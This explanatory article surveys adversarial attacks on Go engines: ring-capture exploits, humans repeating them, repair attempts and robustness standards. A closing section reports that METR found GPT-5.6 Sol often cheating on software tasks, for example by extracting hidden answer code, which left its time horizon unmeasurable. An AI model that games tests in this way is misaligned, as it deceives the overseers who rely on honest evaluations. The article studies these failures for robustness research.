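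These rates are much lower than against KataGo, but a program at novice level should essentially never beat Leela Zero or ELF OpenGo. The adversary was still using KataGo's network to predict its opponent's replies, so both engines kept playing moves it hadn't predicted. The lower rates therefore don't show that the two engines evaluate rings better than KataGo. A human can avoid the prediction problem by adapting to the opponent, and Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, beat Leela Zero using the same strategy.

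### Related searches

Wang and colleagues took their threat model from *Adversarial Policies*, a 2020 paper by Adam Gleave and others. Gleave's team attacked programs that controlled simulated robots and were not superhuman. In such settings, an adversary can often win by causing small changes in what its victim does. In Go, a small change in KataGo's play would still leave a weak opponent far behind, so the adversary had to make KataGo commit a very large mistake.

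Timbers and colleagues were working on a similar method at the same time. They generalised Lisý and Bowling's poker attacker by replacing its poker-specific rules with search and a learned network. Their program, too, used the victim's policy network in its search and played opponents that searched more and more.

The adversary's 65% win rate against AlphaZero with 800 visits is harder to interpret than the results against KataGo, because that AlphaZero was a private copy that had never played a human. Wang and colleagues estimated its strength from its results against other programs, and their estimates ranged from the world's top 300 to slightly above Lee Sedol. It may therefore not have been superhuman, whereas KataGo with 4,096 visits clearly was. KataGo is also public, which allowed Wu and others in the computer Go community to confirm the result against it independently.

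Lan and colleagues searched for positions instead of training an opponent. They took recorded games and added one or two stones where they make no difference, such as deep inside settled territory. The attack succeeded if KataGo then chose a much worse move. To check that the added stones were meaningless, they used KataGo with 800 visits and allowed its estimated chance of winning to change by at most 0.1.

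Each game had about 600,000 altered positions, too many to examine individually. Lan and colleagues shortened the search by working backwards from the end of the game. A point that matters late in a game almost always matters earlier too, so they could exclude it from all earlier positions. They also checked the output of KataGo's network for each altered position before running the slower examiner. Together, these shortcuts usually made the search more than 100 times faster.

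Researchers tested KataGo with search on 19 of AlphaGo Zero's self-play games. By adding stones to the board, they could make KataGo choose a losing move at some point in every game when it used 25 visits, and in 13 of the 19 games when it used 50. Three amateur players reviewed 100 examples from all the experiments and quickly agreed in 90% of them that the added stones were meaningless. When KataGo had used search, the amateurs could identify 70% of its bad moves as mistakes.

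Lan and colleagues also found that playing strength didn't predict how easily the added stones could mislead an engine's value network. The stones badly distorted KataGo's evaluation in 94% of games, compared with 84% for Leela Zero and 87% for ELF OpenGo, although KataGo beats Leela Zero more than 99% of the time with equal search. KataGo's policy network was the hardest of the three to mislead. The results for added stones are all for networks without search.

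Wang and colleagues raise two objections to this attack. First, KataGo's network also takes the most recent moves as input, so the attack gives it an unrealistic history in which it has just wasted a move. Second, an attacker who could choose KataGo's moves would not need subtle positions, because they could make it resign. Lan and colleagues' own results support the first objection. They found that the network relies too heavily on the last move, and that the attack succeeded less often when they averaged the network's output over two move orders.

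They also acknowledged that they couldn't steer KataGo into the positions they had found, and suggested training an opponent to do so. They knew of Wang and colleagues' work but considered the problem unsolved, because the pass-adversary doesn't win under realistic scoring. The cyclic-adversary, which Wang and colleagues added in a later version of their paper, solves it for one kind of position.

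### What people already knew

Some of KataGo's weaknesses were known before the search. Wang and colleagues compiled a list of earlier faults in Go engines, largely from conversations with Wu. It includes ladders, one of the first tactics beginners learn. In a ladder, a threatened group has only one escaping move each turn and the attacker has only one good reply, so the stones zigzag across the board until they reach the edge or another stone. A stone on the far side of the board can decide the outcome, and neural networks often overlook it. KataGo avoids this problem by calculating ladders with ordinary code and giving the results to the network.

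Engines also sometimes failed to detect that they were about to lose a very large group, and KataGo again has ordinary code that counts liberties for the network. The list also includes the Flying Dagger opening, a weakness the project fixed with extra training positions, and Mirror Go, which means copying the opponent's moves on the opposite side of the board. Mirror Go wins occasionally, when the engine doesn't happen to play a good move that breaks the symmetry.

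All of these repairs required someone to know about the fault. Rings are on the list too, which suggests that some developers knew engines judge them badly. But Wang and colleagues say they learned of this only after training the cyclic-adversary, so their search found the weakness without being directed towards it.

The team had reason to suspect that KataGo had serious weaknesses. Team member Michael Dennis had built a position by hand in which Black has several separate columns of stones and needs to connect them to capture a large white group. Black can win with the simple method of connecting two columns whenever White plays in the gap between them, and connecting any two otherwise. When KataGo played both sides, Black lost 40% of the time. The position prompted the project, but it looks nothing like a real game, so it couldn't show that an opponent could exploit such a weakness.

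The same doubt applied to rings. They are very rare in ordinary games, and nobody knew that an opponent could make KataGo build one in game after game, so a developer who knew that KataGo misjudged them could reasonably have given the problem a low priority.

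## Human players who repeated the exploit

Kellin Pelrine, the Go expert on the team that trained the cyclic-adversary, studied its game records and then won with the same strategy without computer help during play.

Pelrine is a strong amateur. The American Go Association, relaying a February 2023 Financial Times report, placed him one level below the top amateur ranking. *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, an essay posted that month on the forum LessWrong, takes him to be a 6-dan amateur and compares this to an international master in chess. The two descriptions agree, since the top amateur rank is usually 7 dan.

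### Pelrine's results

His main opponent was JBXKata005, a bot on the KGS server that ran a customised version of KataGo. The bot had no connection with Wang and colleagues and, ranked 9 dan, was the strongest available on KGS at the time. Slashdot's *Man Beats Machine at Go in Human Victory over AI* reports the press count of 14 wins in 15 games, which matches the team's own. Some outlets named the opponent simply as KataGo, including PC Gamer in *A human has beat an AI*.

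| Opponent | Setting | Pelrine's result |
|---|---|---|
| JBXKata005 | Even games | 14 wins in 15 |
| JBXKata005 | Bot starts with 3, 5 or 9 handicap stones | Won at every handicap |
| KataGo | 100,000 visits | Won the published game |
| Leela Zero | 100,000 visits | Won the published game |
| Leela Zero | 4,096 visits | 6 wins in 9 |

Because Pelrine played only fifteen games against the bot, the 95% interval for his true win rate runs from about 68% to nearly 100%. According to the *Human games* page of game records from FAR AI, the research organisation behind much of the project, he captured the ring even in the game he lost. The bot won that game because it had enough points on the rest of the board.

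The games at 100,000 visits used nearly 800 times the search KataGo needs to pass the best human, which answers the objection that a server bot might not search enough to be superhuman. These games are single examples, so they show that a person can win at that setting but not how often.

The most striking result is Pelrine's win after giving KataGo nine handicap stones. Shin Jin-seo lost a game to KataGo in 2026 even though he received two stones.

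### How a person carries out the attack

Pelrine followed the adversary's plan. He got the engine to form a ring around a small group, then surrounded the ring. He also had to hold enough of the rest of the board for the capture to decide the game, and he failed to do this in the one loss to JBXKata005.

In the game against KataGo with 100,000 visits, Pelrine played White and had his inner group in place by move 36. By move 95 he had arranged the stones so that Black's best local move was to fill in the missing part of the ring, which led KataGo into the trap. Pelrine had surrounded the ring by move 122, and KataGo resigned at move 210, unable to save its stones.

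The attack is risky. At move 95 against Leela Zero, Pelrine passed up a safe connection to try to close the encirclement. Leela Zero could still have survived at move 156 by capturing one of the groups around it, but it missed the danger and had lost the ring by move 199. In the nine-stone game, Pelrine's encirclement still had many gaps at move 141. The bot could easily have made a living group inside it or captured important stones, but it did neither.

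*There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* gives a recipe for the exploit. It warns that the capturing race may look hopeless for the attacker but advises starting to fill the ring's liberties anyway, because the engine will usually play elsewhere, often with the small, slack moves that engines choose when they are far ahead.

In a comment on the essay, Wu said he suspects that KataGo's network counts liberties twice, and he attributed this to its design, in which each layer passes information only between neighbouring points. In a hypothetical case, a ring has six liberties and the stones around it have nine, so the ring will lose the race. A network that counts the six twice gets twelve and rates the ring as safe.

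Wu was over 70% confident in the general idea. He had edited many of the misjudged positions to break the ring while leaving the inner stones surrounded, and the error consistently went away. He also estimated that large rings of this kind arise naturally in fewer than one game in 1,000. Among top professionals, a notable case occurs only every few years and tends to make the Go news.

How good a player has to be to use the exploit is less clear. Pelrine told the Financial Times, in a passage quoted in the forum post *man beats machine at go in human victory over ai*, that the strategy is "not completely trivial but it's not super-difficult", and that an intermediate player could use it. The LessWrong essay says its readers probably couldn't, and recommends the recipe only to people with good basic Go skills. Pelrine's own games can't show whether an intermediate player could succeed, because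 he is far above that level.

### Who beat whom

Tony Wang, another member of the team and a novice at Go, beat the adversary but not KataGo. His wins show that the adversary plays badly against opponents other than KataGo. Pelrine beat KataGo itself, which shows that a person can use the adversary's exploit. Readers could confuse the two players and conclude that a beginner beat the strongest Go engine, because FAR AI's page calls Wang both a novice and an amateur, and the press also called Pelrine an amateur.

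Wang also beat the pass-adversary in two games, by 253.5 and 314.5 points, much larger margins than he had against the cyclic-adversary. The pass-adversary ended the second game with almost nothing on the board. The cyclic-adversary may have lost by less because it has to compete for territory and capture stones.

After Pelrine, players outside the team also beat Go engines with the cyclic attack. Wang and colleagues list such wins against KataGo, Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo, Sai and FineArt, an engine from the Chinese company Tencent. They give no game counts, so the list is evidence of how widespread the weakness is, but not of how reliably people can exploit it.

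When the LessWrong essay appeared, the team knew only of a video on the Chinese site Bilibili in which FineArt and another strong Chinese engine, Golaxy, misjudged prepared ring positions. A team member cautioned in the comments that this didn't prove anyone could reach such positions from an empty board. By the time the paper came out at a conference that summer, someone had beaten FineArt in a game. The person who made the video also appeared to have beaten several versions of KataGo after giving them nine handicap stones.

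### What the human wins add

Pelrine's wins show that the adversary, which wins 97% of its games against KataGo, exploits a weakness that a person can also use, not just an exact sequence of moves that happens to upset one network. He couldn't query the network or memorise replies to every possible move, so he must have learned a general idea and adapted it to each new game. The idea also worked against Leela Zero, an engine he had no special records for. He won six of nine games against it, while the adversary won only 6.1%. Leela Zero used up to ten times as many visits against the adversary, which accounts for some of the difference, but the low end of the 95% interval for Pelrine's win rate is still about 30%.

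The human games also address doubts about the experimental setup. Critics of the pass-adversary had pointed out that it won only under scoring rules that people don't use. Pelrine played JBXKata005, a bot someone else had set up, under ordinary conditions on a public server. In the published games, the bot resigned after losing its stones.

Because human players can repeat the exploit, private engines may be at risk too. An attacker who needs a copy of the engine can't do much against one that its owner keeps private, but Wang and colleagues point out that someone could develop an attack on a free engine, learn the idea and use it against a private one.

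None of this shows that people would have found the weakness unaided, because Pelrine had the adversary's games to learn from.

### The dispute over "superhuman"

*There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* argues that an engine that regularly loses to strong amateurs isn't superhuman. An earlier version described Go as "unsolved". The author dropped the word after commenters objected that a solved game is one whose result under perfect play is known, which was never true of Go.

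One commenter still found the title misleading because, in his view, people had carried out a strategy that a KataGo-style program found with a large amount of computing power. The essay's author answered that this is ordinary preparation, and that players win by knowing things their opponents don't, wherever they learned them. Anyone due to play Magnus Carlsen, for many years the world's best chess player, would study his games with a computer and use whatever it found.

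The commenter replied with a thought experiment in which somebody trains a program against Carlsen by querying a perfect simulator of him millions of times. If a person then beat Carlsen using what the program found, the commenter doubted that this would count as really beating him. The author disagreed, arguing that no one can memorise millions of variations, so the program would have to supply a compact idea, and playing chess consists of learning and applying ideas. But the author allowed that if two absurd opening moves made Carlsen play at random from then on, using them wouldn't count as beating him.

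This exchange shows that engines and people have not been tested equally. KataGo stayed frozen while the adversary played a million games against it. A professional playing ten games a day would need about 270 years to play that many, and would learn from the losses. Nobody has searched a top player for weaknesses as thoroughly as Wang and colleagues searched KataGo, so it is not certain that such a search would find none. The essay's author expects that it would find flaws in Carlsen's play, but only ones that another elite grandmaster could exploit. That seems likely, because ordinary players easily see the danger to a ring, but it is a guess.

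Learning from losses also helps make people reliable. JBXKata005 lost 14 games to the same plan, whereas a professional would presumably have become suspicious after two or three.

The essay's title is plural, and KataGo's defeats alone don't support that. The commenter objected that the attack hardly worked on other engines. A member of the team replied that even the adversary's 3.5% win rate against ELF OpenGo was far too high for a player that loses to a novice. A human who won 3.5% of games against the world's top player would be rated about 3,245, within the top 250. He also mentioned Pelrine's win over Leela Zero, and the commenter withdrew the objection.

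Stuart Russell, a computer scientist and co-author of the paper, said that people have been "far too hasty to ascribe superhuman levels of intelligence to machines", according to *Man Beats AI at Go* (2023), a repost of part of the Financial Times article. One weakness in one game is weak evidence for such a general claim about intelligence. Wu's estimate of how rare rings are supports Russell's more specific point that the engines handle only situations like those they have been exposed to before.

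People in professional Go mostly still use "superhuman" in its ordinary sense. Shin told Seoul Shinmun, in *AI·인간의 미래, ‘공존’에 달렸다… 맞설 수 없다면 ‘동행’이 답이다* (2026), that beating an AI in an even game would be impossible even if all of humanity made it a goal. Kyunghyang Shinmun's July 2026 column *신공지능* states that nobody had beaten an AI between Lee Sedol's win in 2016 and Shin's handicap match. Pelrine had won 14 even games against AI by early 2023, so both statements are wrong unless wins by the ring strategy are excluded.

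It is hard to separate tricks from good play, however. Everyone counts Lee's win against AlphaGo, but according to the same column, he said on television in April 2026 that his winning move was a trick he tried because he could hardly win by normal means.

Most of the dispute is over what "superhuman" means. KataGo is stronger than any human in ordinary play, and Pelrine's wins don't affect the evidence for that. But the versions he played were not superhuman if the word means that no human can beat the engine regularly.

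### Ke Jie's claims of August 2026

Ke Jie, a Chinese professional with eight world titles, lost all three of his games against AlphaGo in 2017. In August 2026 he became a prominent advocate of the exploit. NetEase's *柯洁：人类能赢围棋AI了！靠的不是硬实力是强行扮弱智 装傻欺骗AI* (2026) reports in its headline his message that humans can now beat Go AIs by playing dumb rather than through real strength.

iFeng's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026), an article that a user uploaded to the site, describes the livestream in which he said this. Ke explained that people had used a very weak AI to attack a strong one and then discovered that humans could do the same. The player makes chaotic moves, the AI follows along, and it gradually loses, even with a nine-stone head start. He added that he would certainly have beaten AlphaGo if he had known about the bug at the time.

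Ke's account of the history is accurate, and Pelrine had demonstrated the nine-stone win more than three years earlier. But the article gives no game record, engine version or search setting to support Ke's claim about today's best engines. KataGo had been training on ring positions since December 2022, so wins over the engines of early 2023 don't show that the same method beats those of 2026.

His claim about AlphaGo is plausible but untested, because DeepMind never released the program. Wu tried ring positions on Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo, three engines built on DeepMind's published methods, and all of them misjudged the rings as badly as KataGo did. AlphaGo may well have had the same weakness, though Wu also noted that engines differ in style, which can make it easier or harder to draw them into forming a ring.

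Chaotic play alone is not enough to beat KataGo reliably. Wang and colleagues tested simple programs that placed stones at random, filled the edges of the board, spiralled around it or mirrored KataGo's moves. The edge program did best, winning 45% of its games as White against KataGo without search, mostly because of the komi. None of the four did well once KataGo used as few as four visits per move.

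## Attempts to repair the weakness

KataGo starts about 14% of its self-play games from prepared positions that rarely come up in ordinary play. The project had used this method to correct KataGo's play in the Flying Dagger opening, and in December 2022 David Wu applied it to rings. He wrote positions based on the cyclic-adversary's strategy and started 0.08% of self-play games from them. KataGo plays both sides in these games, so if one copy captures the ring, the network gets an example of a ring that died. Online players found more arrangements that KataGo misjudged, and the share grew to a few tenths of a percent as Wu added them.

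The repair worked against the original adversary. By May 2023, KataGo won 1,882 of 2,000 games against it even without search, according to *Early adversarial training*, a page on the research team's website. The team then resumed training the adversary against the repaired network. The retrained adversary won 188 of 400 games (47%) when KataGo used 4,096 visits, and 7 of 40 at 100,000 visits. It still captured rings, but now built them at the middle of one side of the board instead of in a corner.

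Tseng and colleagues later attacked KataGo networks that had trained on ring positions for longer. They also tried two repairs of their own, one using repeated rounds of attack and defence and the other using a different kind of neural network. They found an attacker that beat each repaired engine, though some engines needed more search than others to resist.

### Three standards of robustness

A repaired engine may still lose now and then, so Tseng and colleagues define three standards for judging it.

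An engine is *human-robust* if there is no point in its games where a person of ordinary skill could take over some decisions and consistently get a much better result. An all-knowing observer picks when the person takes over, because no player could guess when a superhuman engine is about to blunder. The person gets no hindsight and must choose the better move on purpose. Some beginners waste moves capturing stones that are already dead, which happens to protect them against the ring attack. This doesn't count, because they would stop doing it as they improved.

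*Training-compute robustness* is the least computation that would produce a successful attacker. For an engine *σ* and a chosen level *p*, it is

$$R_p(\sigma) = \min \{\, C(\tau) : \tau \text{ beats } \sigma \text{ in at least a fraction } 1-p \text{ of games} \,\}$$

where *C*(*τ*) is the cost of training the attacker *τ*, which may use no more computation per move than *σ*. Nobody can try every way of training an attacker, so experiments give only an upper limit. If an attacker that took 3,671 GPU-days to train wins 75% of games, then *R*<sub>0.25</sub> is at most 3,671. (A GPU-day here is a day's computation on one V100 graphics processor.) An engine wins half its games against an exact copy, so *R*<sub>0.5</sub> can never exceed the cost of training the engine itself.

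*Inference-compute robustness* is how quickly an engine's results against an attacker improve when the engine searches more. For comparison, Tseng and colleagues let each engine play a copy of itself whose search stayed fixed. An engine fails this standard if it needs more extra search to beat the attacker than to beat its copy.

### Training on known attacks

The table shows how KataGo's networks did against the attackers trained to beat them. The compute share is the attacker's training compute divided by the network's, counting any training carried over from an earlier attacker.

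| KataGo network | Attacker | KataGo's visits | Compute share | Games won by attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, before the repair | Original cyclic-adversary | 4,096 | 10% | 97% |
| 2022, before the repair | Original cyclic-adversary | 10 million | 10% | 72% |
| May 2023 | Original, trained further | 4,096 | 13% | 47% |
| December 2023 | Gift adversary | 512 | 6% | 91% |
| December 2023 | Second ring attacker | 4,096 | 13% | 65% |
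| December 2023 | Second ring attacker | 65,536 | 13% | 27% |
| May 2024 | Big-ring attacker | 4,096 | 9% | 75% |
| May 2024 | Big-ring attacker | 65,536 | 9% | 56% |

The first row has 10% where Wang and colleagues had 14% because Tseng and colleagues put the cost of training KataGo higher.

The gift adversary exploits a weakness unrelated to rings. It starts with a group of its own that is dead because it has only one eye. KataGo needlessly adds a stone nearby, which lets the adversary capture two stones by playing one. KataGo would normally recapture that stone, but the ko rule forbids it because it would recreate an earlier position. This gives the adversary time to make a second eye, which brings its group back to life. KataGo's network receives an input that marks moves forbidden by this rule, and the gift would gain KataGo nothing even if the rule didn't exist.

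*Positional adversarial training*, another page on the team's website, goes through one of these games. KataGo puts its chance of winning at 98% by move 24. At move 344 it gives away two stones and revives a large group, but it still seems ahead. At move 366 it makes the same mistake on the other side of the board and goes on to lose by 10.5 points.

The gift attack becomes much less effective once KataGo uses more than about 1,000 visits. The attack works only if KataGo searches enough to favor the gift but not enough to find what follows, and a larger search is more likely to find it. Pelrine reproduced the gift when KataGo used a single visit but failed in several attempts at 256 and 512 visits. Wu found that older networks also misevaluated gift positions, so the ring training probably didn't cause the weakness.

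Ring attacks remained the more serious problem because they still worked when the engine used a lot of search. In February 2024 Wu added positions from the gift adversary and the second ring attacker to the training. Against the May network, the gift adversary won none of 200 games at 512 visits, and the second ring attacker's win rate at 4,096 visits was 3%, down from 65%. Tseng and colleagues then trained the big-ring attacker, which won most of its games against that network.

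People can also use the new ring attacks. Pelrine needed more than 20 attempts to beat the December 2023 network at 512 visits with the second attacker's method. He won when his last threat against the ring was also an ordinary, valuable capture, which may have hidden its real purpose. With the big-ring method, he beat the same network at 4,096 visits on his third attempt.

### Nine rounds of attack and defence

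KataGo's training used fixed positions that people had prepared. Tseng and colleagues wanted a repair that needed no Go expertise, so they had the engine play against its attackers.

The researchers started with the engine's 2022 network and the original attacker, cyclic-adversary. In each round, the engine played 18% of its training games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself, which preserved its general skill. When the engine's win rate levelled off, they stopped and trained the attacker against the improved engine. After nine rounds of defence, they trained a ninth new attacker to test the final engine. They also trained two attackers from scratch that had never played the intermediate versions.

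| Attacker | Engine's visits | Compute share | Games won by attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ninth attacker | 4,096 | 26% | 59% |
| Ninth attacker | 65,536 | 26% | 42% |
| First fresh attacker | 512 | 5% | 81% |
| First fresh attacker | 4,096 | 5% | 4% |
| Second fresh attacker | 512 | 9% | 91% |
| Second fresh attacker | 4,096 | 9% | 5% |

With 256 visits, each version of the engine soon won over 95% of games against the attacker it was training on, and it could generally beat the earlier attackers too. But its win rate rarely reached 100%, even though its opponent played badly by any normal standard.

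All the attackers used rings, with different stones inside. The second built a very large inner group, the seventh and eighth used groups involving ko fights, and the ninth settled on a small diamond of stones. A person would see these as the same attack, and an amateur can stop virtually any of them by capturing the inner group before the ring runs out of liberties, so the final engine wasn't human-robust. It had learned to defend against particular kinds of ring, and a new kind of inner group could still defeat it.

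The first fresh attacker uses the most elaborate method. It gets the engine to link parts of the engine's ring with bamboo joints, a shape with two pairs of stones one space apart. A bamboo joint is normally secure because if the opponent plays one of the two points between the pairs, the owner can play the other. The attacker then threatens to cut a joint when connecting it uses up the ring's own liberties. The engine connects, and the attacker captures the whole ring on the next move.

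The second fresh attacker passes for its first few moves, then builds a ring. When the attacker plays Black, the engine could win at once on komi by passing too, but a setting prevents it from doing so. Tseng and colleagues expect that with the setting off, training would have found some other ring attack.

The ninth attacker also won 36% of its games against KataGo's December 2023 network at 4,096 visits, although it had never trained against that network. Its compute share in this matchup was about 22%. The two engines had been repaired differently, so the result suggests that both repairs left some of the same ring positions uncorrected.

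### Changing the neural network

KataGo and the other engines that lost to ring attacks use, or very probably use, convolutional networks. In these networks, information needs many layers to travel around a large ring, and Wu's explanation that the network counts liberties twice depends partly on this design.

A transformer can combine information from distant parts of the board within a single layer. Tseng and colleagues tested an engine against two professionals that uses a vision transformer, a version made for images, to process the board in squares of two by two points. The engine learned only from games against itself.

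The original cyclic-adversary won 2.5% of games against this engine at 512 visits without further training. After further training, it won 78% at 65,536 visits. *Vision transformer*, the team's page on the experiment, also includes a game in which Pelrine beats the engine with a ring at 65,536 visits.

Training the attacker took 4.67 times as much compute as training the transformer engine it targeted, because the engine had only 563 GPU-days of training. The extra training against the transformer took 409 GPU-days, or 73% of the engine's total. The experiment therefore shows that a transformer can have the ring weakness, but not that the weakness was easy to exploit.

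Tseng and colleagues trained a convolutional network the same way for comparison. Both networks became more vulnerable to the original adversary as they became stronger, but the convolutional one became vulnerable at a lower level of strength, which is slight evidence in the transformer's favour.

A hybrid of the two designs did better in another experiment. Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, compared a fully convolutional network of ten blocks with a hybrid in which three of the ten were transformer blocks. Both learned from a million games between strong amateurs on the Tygem server. They then played the cyclic-adversary from 24 positions in which a ring was already forming, with 30 games from each position. The adversary won 70% of its games against the convolutional network and 24% against the hybrid.

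The hybrid also predicted ladder outcomes better, getting 80% right compared with 59%. But more transformer blocks did not always help. On a 9 by 9 board, a purely transformer network won 40% of its games against a set of KataGo networks, a purely convolutional one won 55%, and the best hybrid won 61%.

The fall from 70% to 24% is large, but the adversary had no further training against either network. KataGo's repaired networks did much better than this against the original adversary, but lost heavily once that adversary resumed training. The hybrid's performance against an attacker trained to beat it is unknown.

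### Competing explanations of the weakness

The transformer results show that the weakness can occur without convolution, though Ju and colleagues' comparison suggests that network design affects how severe it is. Tseng and colleagues don't rule out that a much deeper transformer would evaluate rings correctly, but they doubt it because their transformer also misevaluated a ring on an 11 by 11 board, where information has a shorter distance to travel. At 512 visits, it estimated White's chance of winning at 80% in a position that Black is winning. When they changed one stone to break the ring, the estimate fell to 2%.

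The researchers think the most likely remaining cause is self-play. An engine that plays only copies of itself may learn a way of judging groups that works in those games, and its copies won't exploit its misjudgment of ring-shaped groups. The theory behind self-play doesn't rule this out, because it assumes that training covers every position.

Ju and colleagues' convolutional network learned from human games and still lost most of its games from ring positions. This is evidence against blaming self-play alone, although the network is small and may misjudge many other things. Rings hardly ever occur in human games or self-play, so a shortage of examples would explain the weakness in both cases.

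A shortage of examples can't be the whole explanation either. In the nine-round experiment, nearly a fifth of the engine's training games were against opponents that attack with rings, yet it still misjudged rings with an unfamiliar interior. This suggests a more general limitation of deep learning, which is that networks often fit their training examples without learning the simple rule behind them. The three causes may well work together, with the shortage of examples leaving the error in place, the network design making it better or worse, and poor generalisation making it hard to remove. An informative next experiment would be to train the hybrid by self-play and then train a fresh attacker against it.

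### What the repairs gained and what they cost

Tseng and colleagues' repairs made KataGo harder to beat. The 2022 network lost 72% of its games to the original adversary at 10 million visits. With less than a hundredth of that search, at 65,536 visits, the May 2024 network lost 56% to its strongest attacker and the nine-round engine lost 42% to its own. Extra search helped much more against some attackers than others. The two fresh attackers and the gift adversary stopped working at high visits, and the engines were fairly robust by the inference-compute standard against the first fresh attacker and the gift adversary. Against the strongest ring attackers, the engines needed more extra search than they would need to beat copies of themselves.

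The repairs only slightly reduced the engines' ordinary playing strength. At 4,096 visits each, the nine-round engine lost 66% of its games to the 2022 network it came from. That makes it about 107 Elo points weaker, but it is still far stronger than any human. KataGo's own networks kept getting stronger while they trained on ring positions.

Stopping a known attack also took little compute. The nine defences took 282 GPU-days in total, while the nine attacks took 5,114, about 18 times as much.

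The paper's introduction makes the repairs look less effective. It reports that further training, with only 8% of the computation used for the defence, raised the adversary's win rate against KataGo's repaired network from 0% to 92%, and that the ninth attacker had a 90% win rate. It doesn't state the number of visits for either rate. In the detailed results at 4,096 visits, the big-ring attacker won 75% of games and the ninth attacker won 59%, so the higher figures presumably come from games in which the engine searched less.

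The 8% seems to have a different basis from the 9% in the table. The big-ring attacker took 1,448 GPU-days beyond the original adversary, which is 8% of the 18,412 GPU-days that KataGo's training took from December 2022 to May 2024. But nearly all of that training was ordinary self-play that would have happened anyway. If a game from a ring position takes about as much compute as any other, the 0.08% to 0.3% share for such games comes to only 15 to 55 GPU-days. By that estimate, the attack took at least 25 times as much compute as the repair.

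Training an engine on known attacks doesn't put the defender ahead, because somebody has to find each new attack before the engine can train on it, and finding it takes the most work. The defender also has to deal with every method that works, since an attacker needs only one.

### Why a passed retest does not certify a repair

The obvious way to check a repair is to rerun the old attack. KataGo's May 2024 network won all 200 games against the gift adversary. By the formula for a clean record, this puts its failure rate against that adversary, at that search setting, below about 1.5%. But the network had just trained on positions from this adversary's games, and the adversary couldn't change its play in response. The test therefore shows that the network learned to beat this adversary, but gives almost no information about how it would do against others.

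The big-ring attacker was trained from the adversary that had beaten the May 2023 network. This took 293 more GPU-days, less than 1% of the compute used to train KataGo. The attacker also won 35% of its games against the December 2023 network at 65,536 visits, more than the attacker trained to beat that network. The weakness therefore existed before Wu's second repair, which didn't remove it.

A fresh attacker is a much better test, but if it fails, its training may have gone badly. In the nine-round experiment, the fifth, sixth and eighth attackers did poorly against the engines they were meant to beat, so those engines might have seemed secure. The ninth attacker later beat all of those engines, even at high visits. The first fresh attacker won only 4% of games against the final engine at 4,096 visits, while the ninth attacker won 59%. If Tseng and colleagues had trained only that fresh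 attacker, they could have concluded that the repair worked at that setting.

An attacker's training is hard to predict. The original adversary made little progress for several hundred GPU-days, then suddenly found a method that worked against deep search. Another attempt, which started from a copy of KataGo's network, had made no progress against the 2022 network after 50 million training steps.

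The gift adversary's training nearly went wrong in a different way. The adversary learned to prolong games with ko fights until they reached the move limit, when the program scored the unfinished board. At one point 59% of its games ended this way. Tseng and colleagues changed the scoring to count these games as losses, then penalized them more heavily than ordinary losses, and the stalling stopped. If they had missed the problem, the run might have ended before the adversary found the gift.

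For these reasons, tests can lower the estimate of an engine's training-compute robustness but can't establish a minimum. If several well-funded attackers started from different points and all failed, more confidence would be reasonable. Certifying a repair would require a proof that covers every position an opponent can bring about, which is out of reach on a full-size board. Wu considers even 8 by 8 Go only tentatively solved, and the new attacks work only on boards of at least 11 by 11.

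### Population training and other alternatives

In population training, an engine plays many different opponents. This did much better than self-play in Balduzzi and colleagues' two small games. One version repeatedly trains a new player to beat a mixture of the existing ones, then adds it to the population. If one of these players discovered ring attacks, the others would have to learn to deal with them. DeepMind used a population to reach grandmaster level in the video game StarCraft II.

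Tseng and colleagues call the approach promising but didn't test it, so its effect on a Go engine's ring weakness is unknown. It may need too much computation, because each new player has to search for ways to beat the others, and that kind of search took up most of the computation in the nine-round experiment. A larger population would help only if its members found different weaknesses, but nine successive attackers all found rings.

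They also suggest looking for faster ways to generate attacks, so an engine can train on many more, and letting an engine keep learning while in use.

### The state of current KataGo networks

The newest network that Tseng and colleagues attacked is from May 2024. The KataGo project began releasing larger and stronger networks that same month, but Tseng and colleagues left them out because running them would have required changes to their own version of the program. The KataGo project published more strong networks in March and April 2026 and began using the April one for self-play. It has since released transformer networks. AI Sensei, a company that sells Go analysis, reports that these play significantly better with the same amount of search and misread complicated fights less often.

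None of this shows whether the ring weakness remains. The newer networks may have trained on far more ring positions, and the hybrid's results suggest that transformer layers could help them judge rings. But Tseng and colleagues' transformer lost to ring attacks, and the two networks they tracked during training both became more vulnerable as they got stronger.

Anyone can check within minutes whether a current network still misjudges the old ring positions. Checking for new kinds of rings would require training another attacker, and so far every KataGo network that researchers have attacked this way has lost a large share of its games.

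## Tests of frontier models: measured ability and hidden failures

Frontier models, the most capable general AI models at a given time, could combine high ability with hidden failures, as KataGo does. Some of the best evidence from 2026 concerns OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and its successor, GPT-6 Astra, released in September. Even ability is harder to measure in these models than it is in Go.

### Cheating and GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon

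METR (2026), a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, tried to measure how long a software task GPT-5.6 Sol can complete. It used more than 100 tasks that take people between a few minutes and a whole day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. METR's method fits a curve to the results, of the same kind as the Elo formula. It relates the chance of success *p* to the time *t* that a task takes a skilled person:

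$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here *h* is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, and *β* is how steeply its success rate falls as tasks get longer.

In an invented example, a model completes 90% of one-hour tasks and 60% of eight-hour tasks. The curve through those two points falls to 50% at about 13 hours, which is the model's time horizon. If the model completed 80% of the eight-hour tasks instead, the horizon would be about 280 hours. That figure comes from extending the curve far beyond the longest tasks, which take eight hours.

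GPT-5.6 Sol's results were sensitive in a similar way because it often cheated. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often than with any other public model it had tested in the same setup, and it calculated the horizon in three ways:

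| How METR counted cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

None of the three ways of scoring cheating attempts is clearly right. Counting an attempt as a failure may underrate a model that could have solved the task honestly, while counting it as a success credits the model with work it didn't do. Leaving the attempts out removed all the data for several long tasks, and long tasks are the most informative for a model this capable. METR doesn't consider any of the figures a robust measurement.

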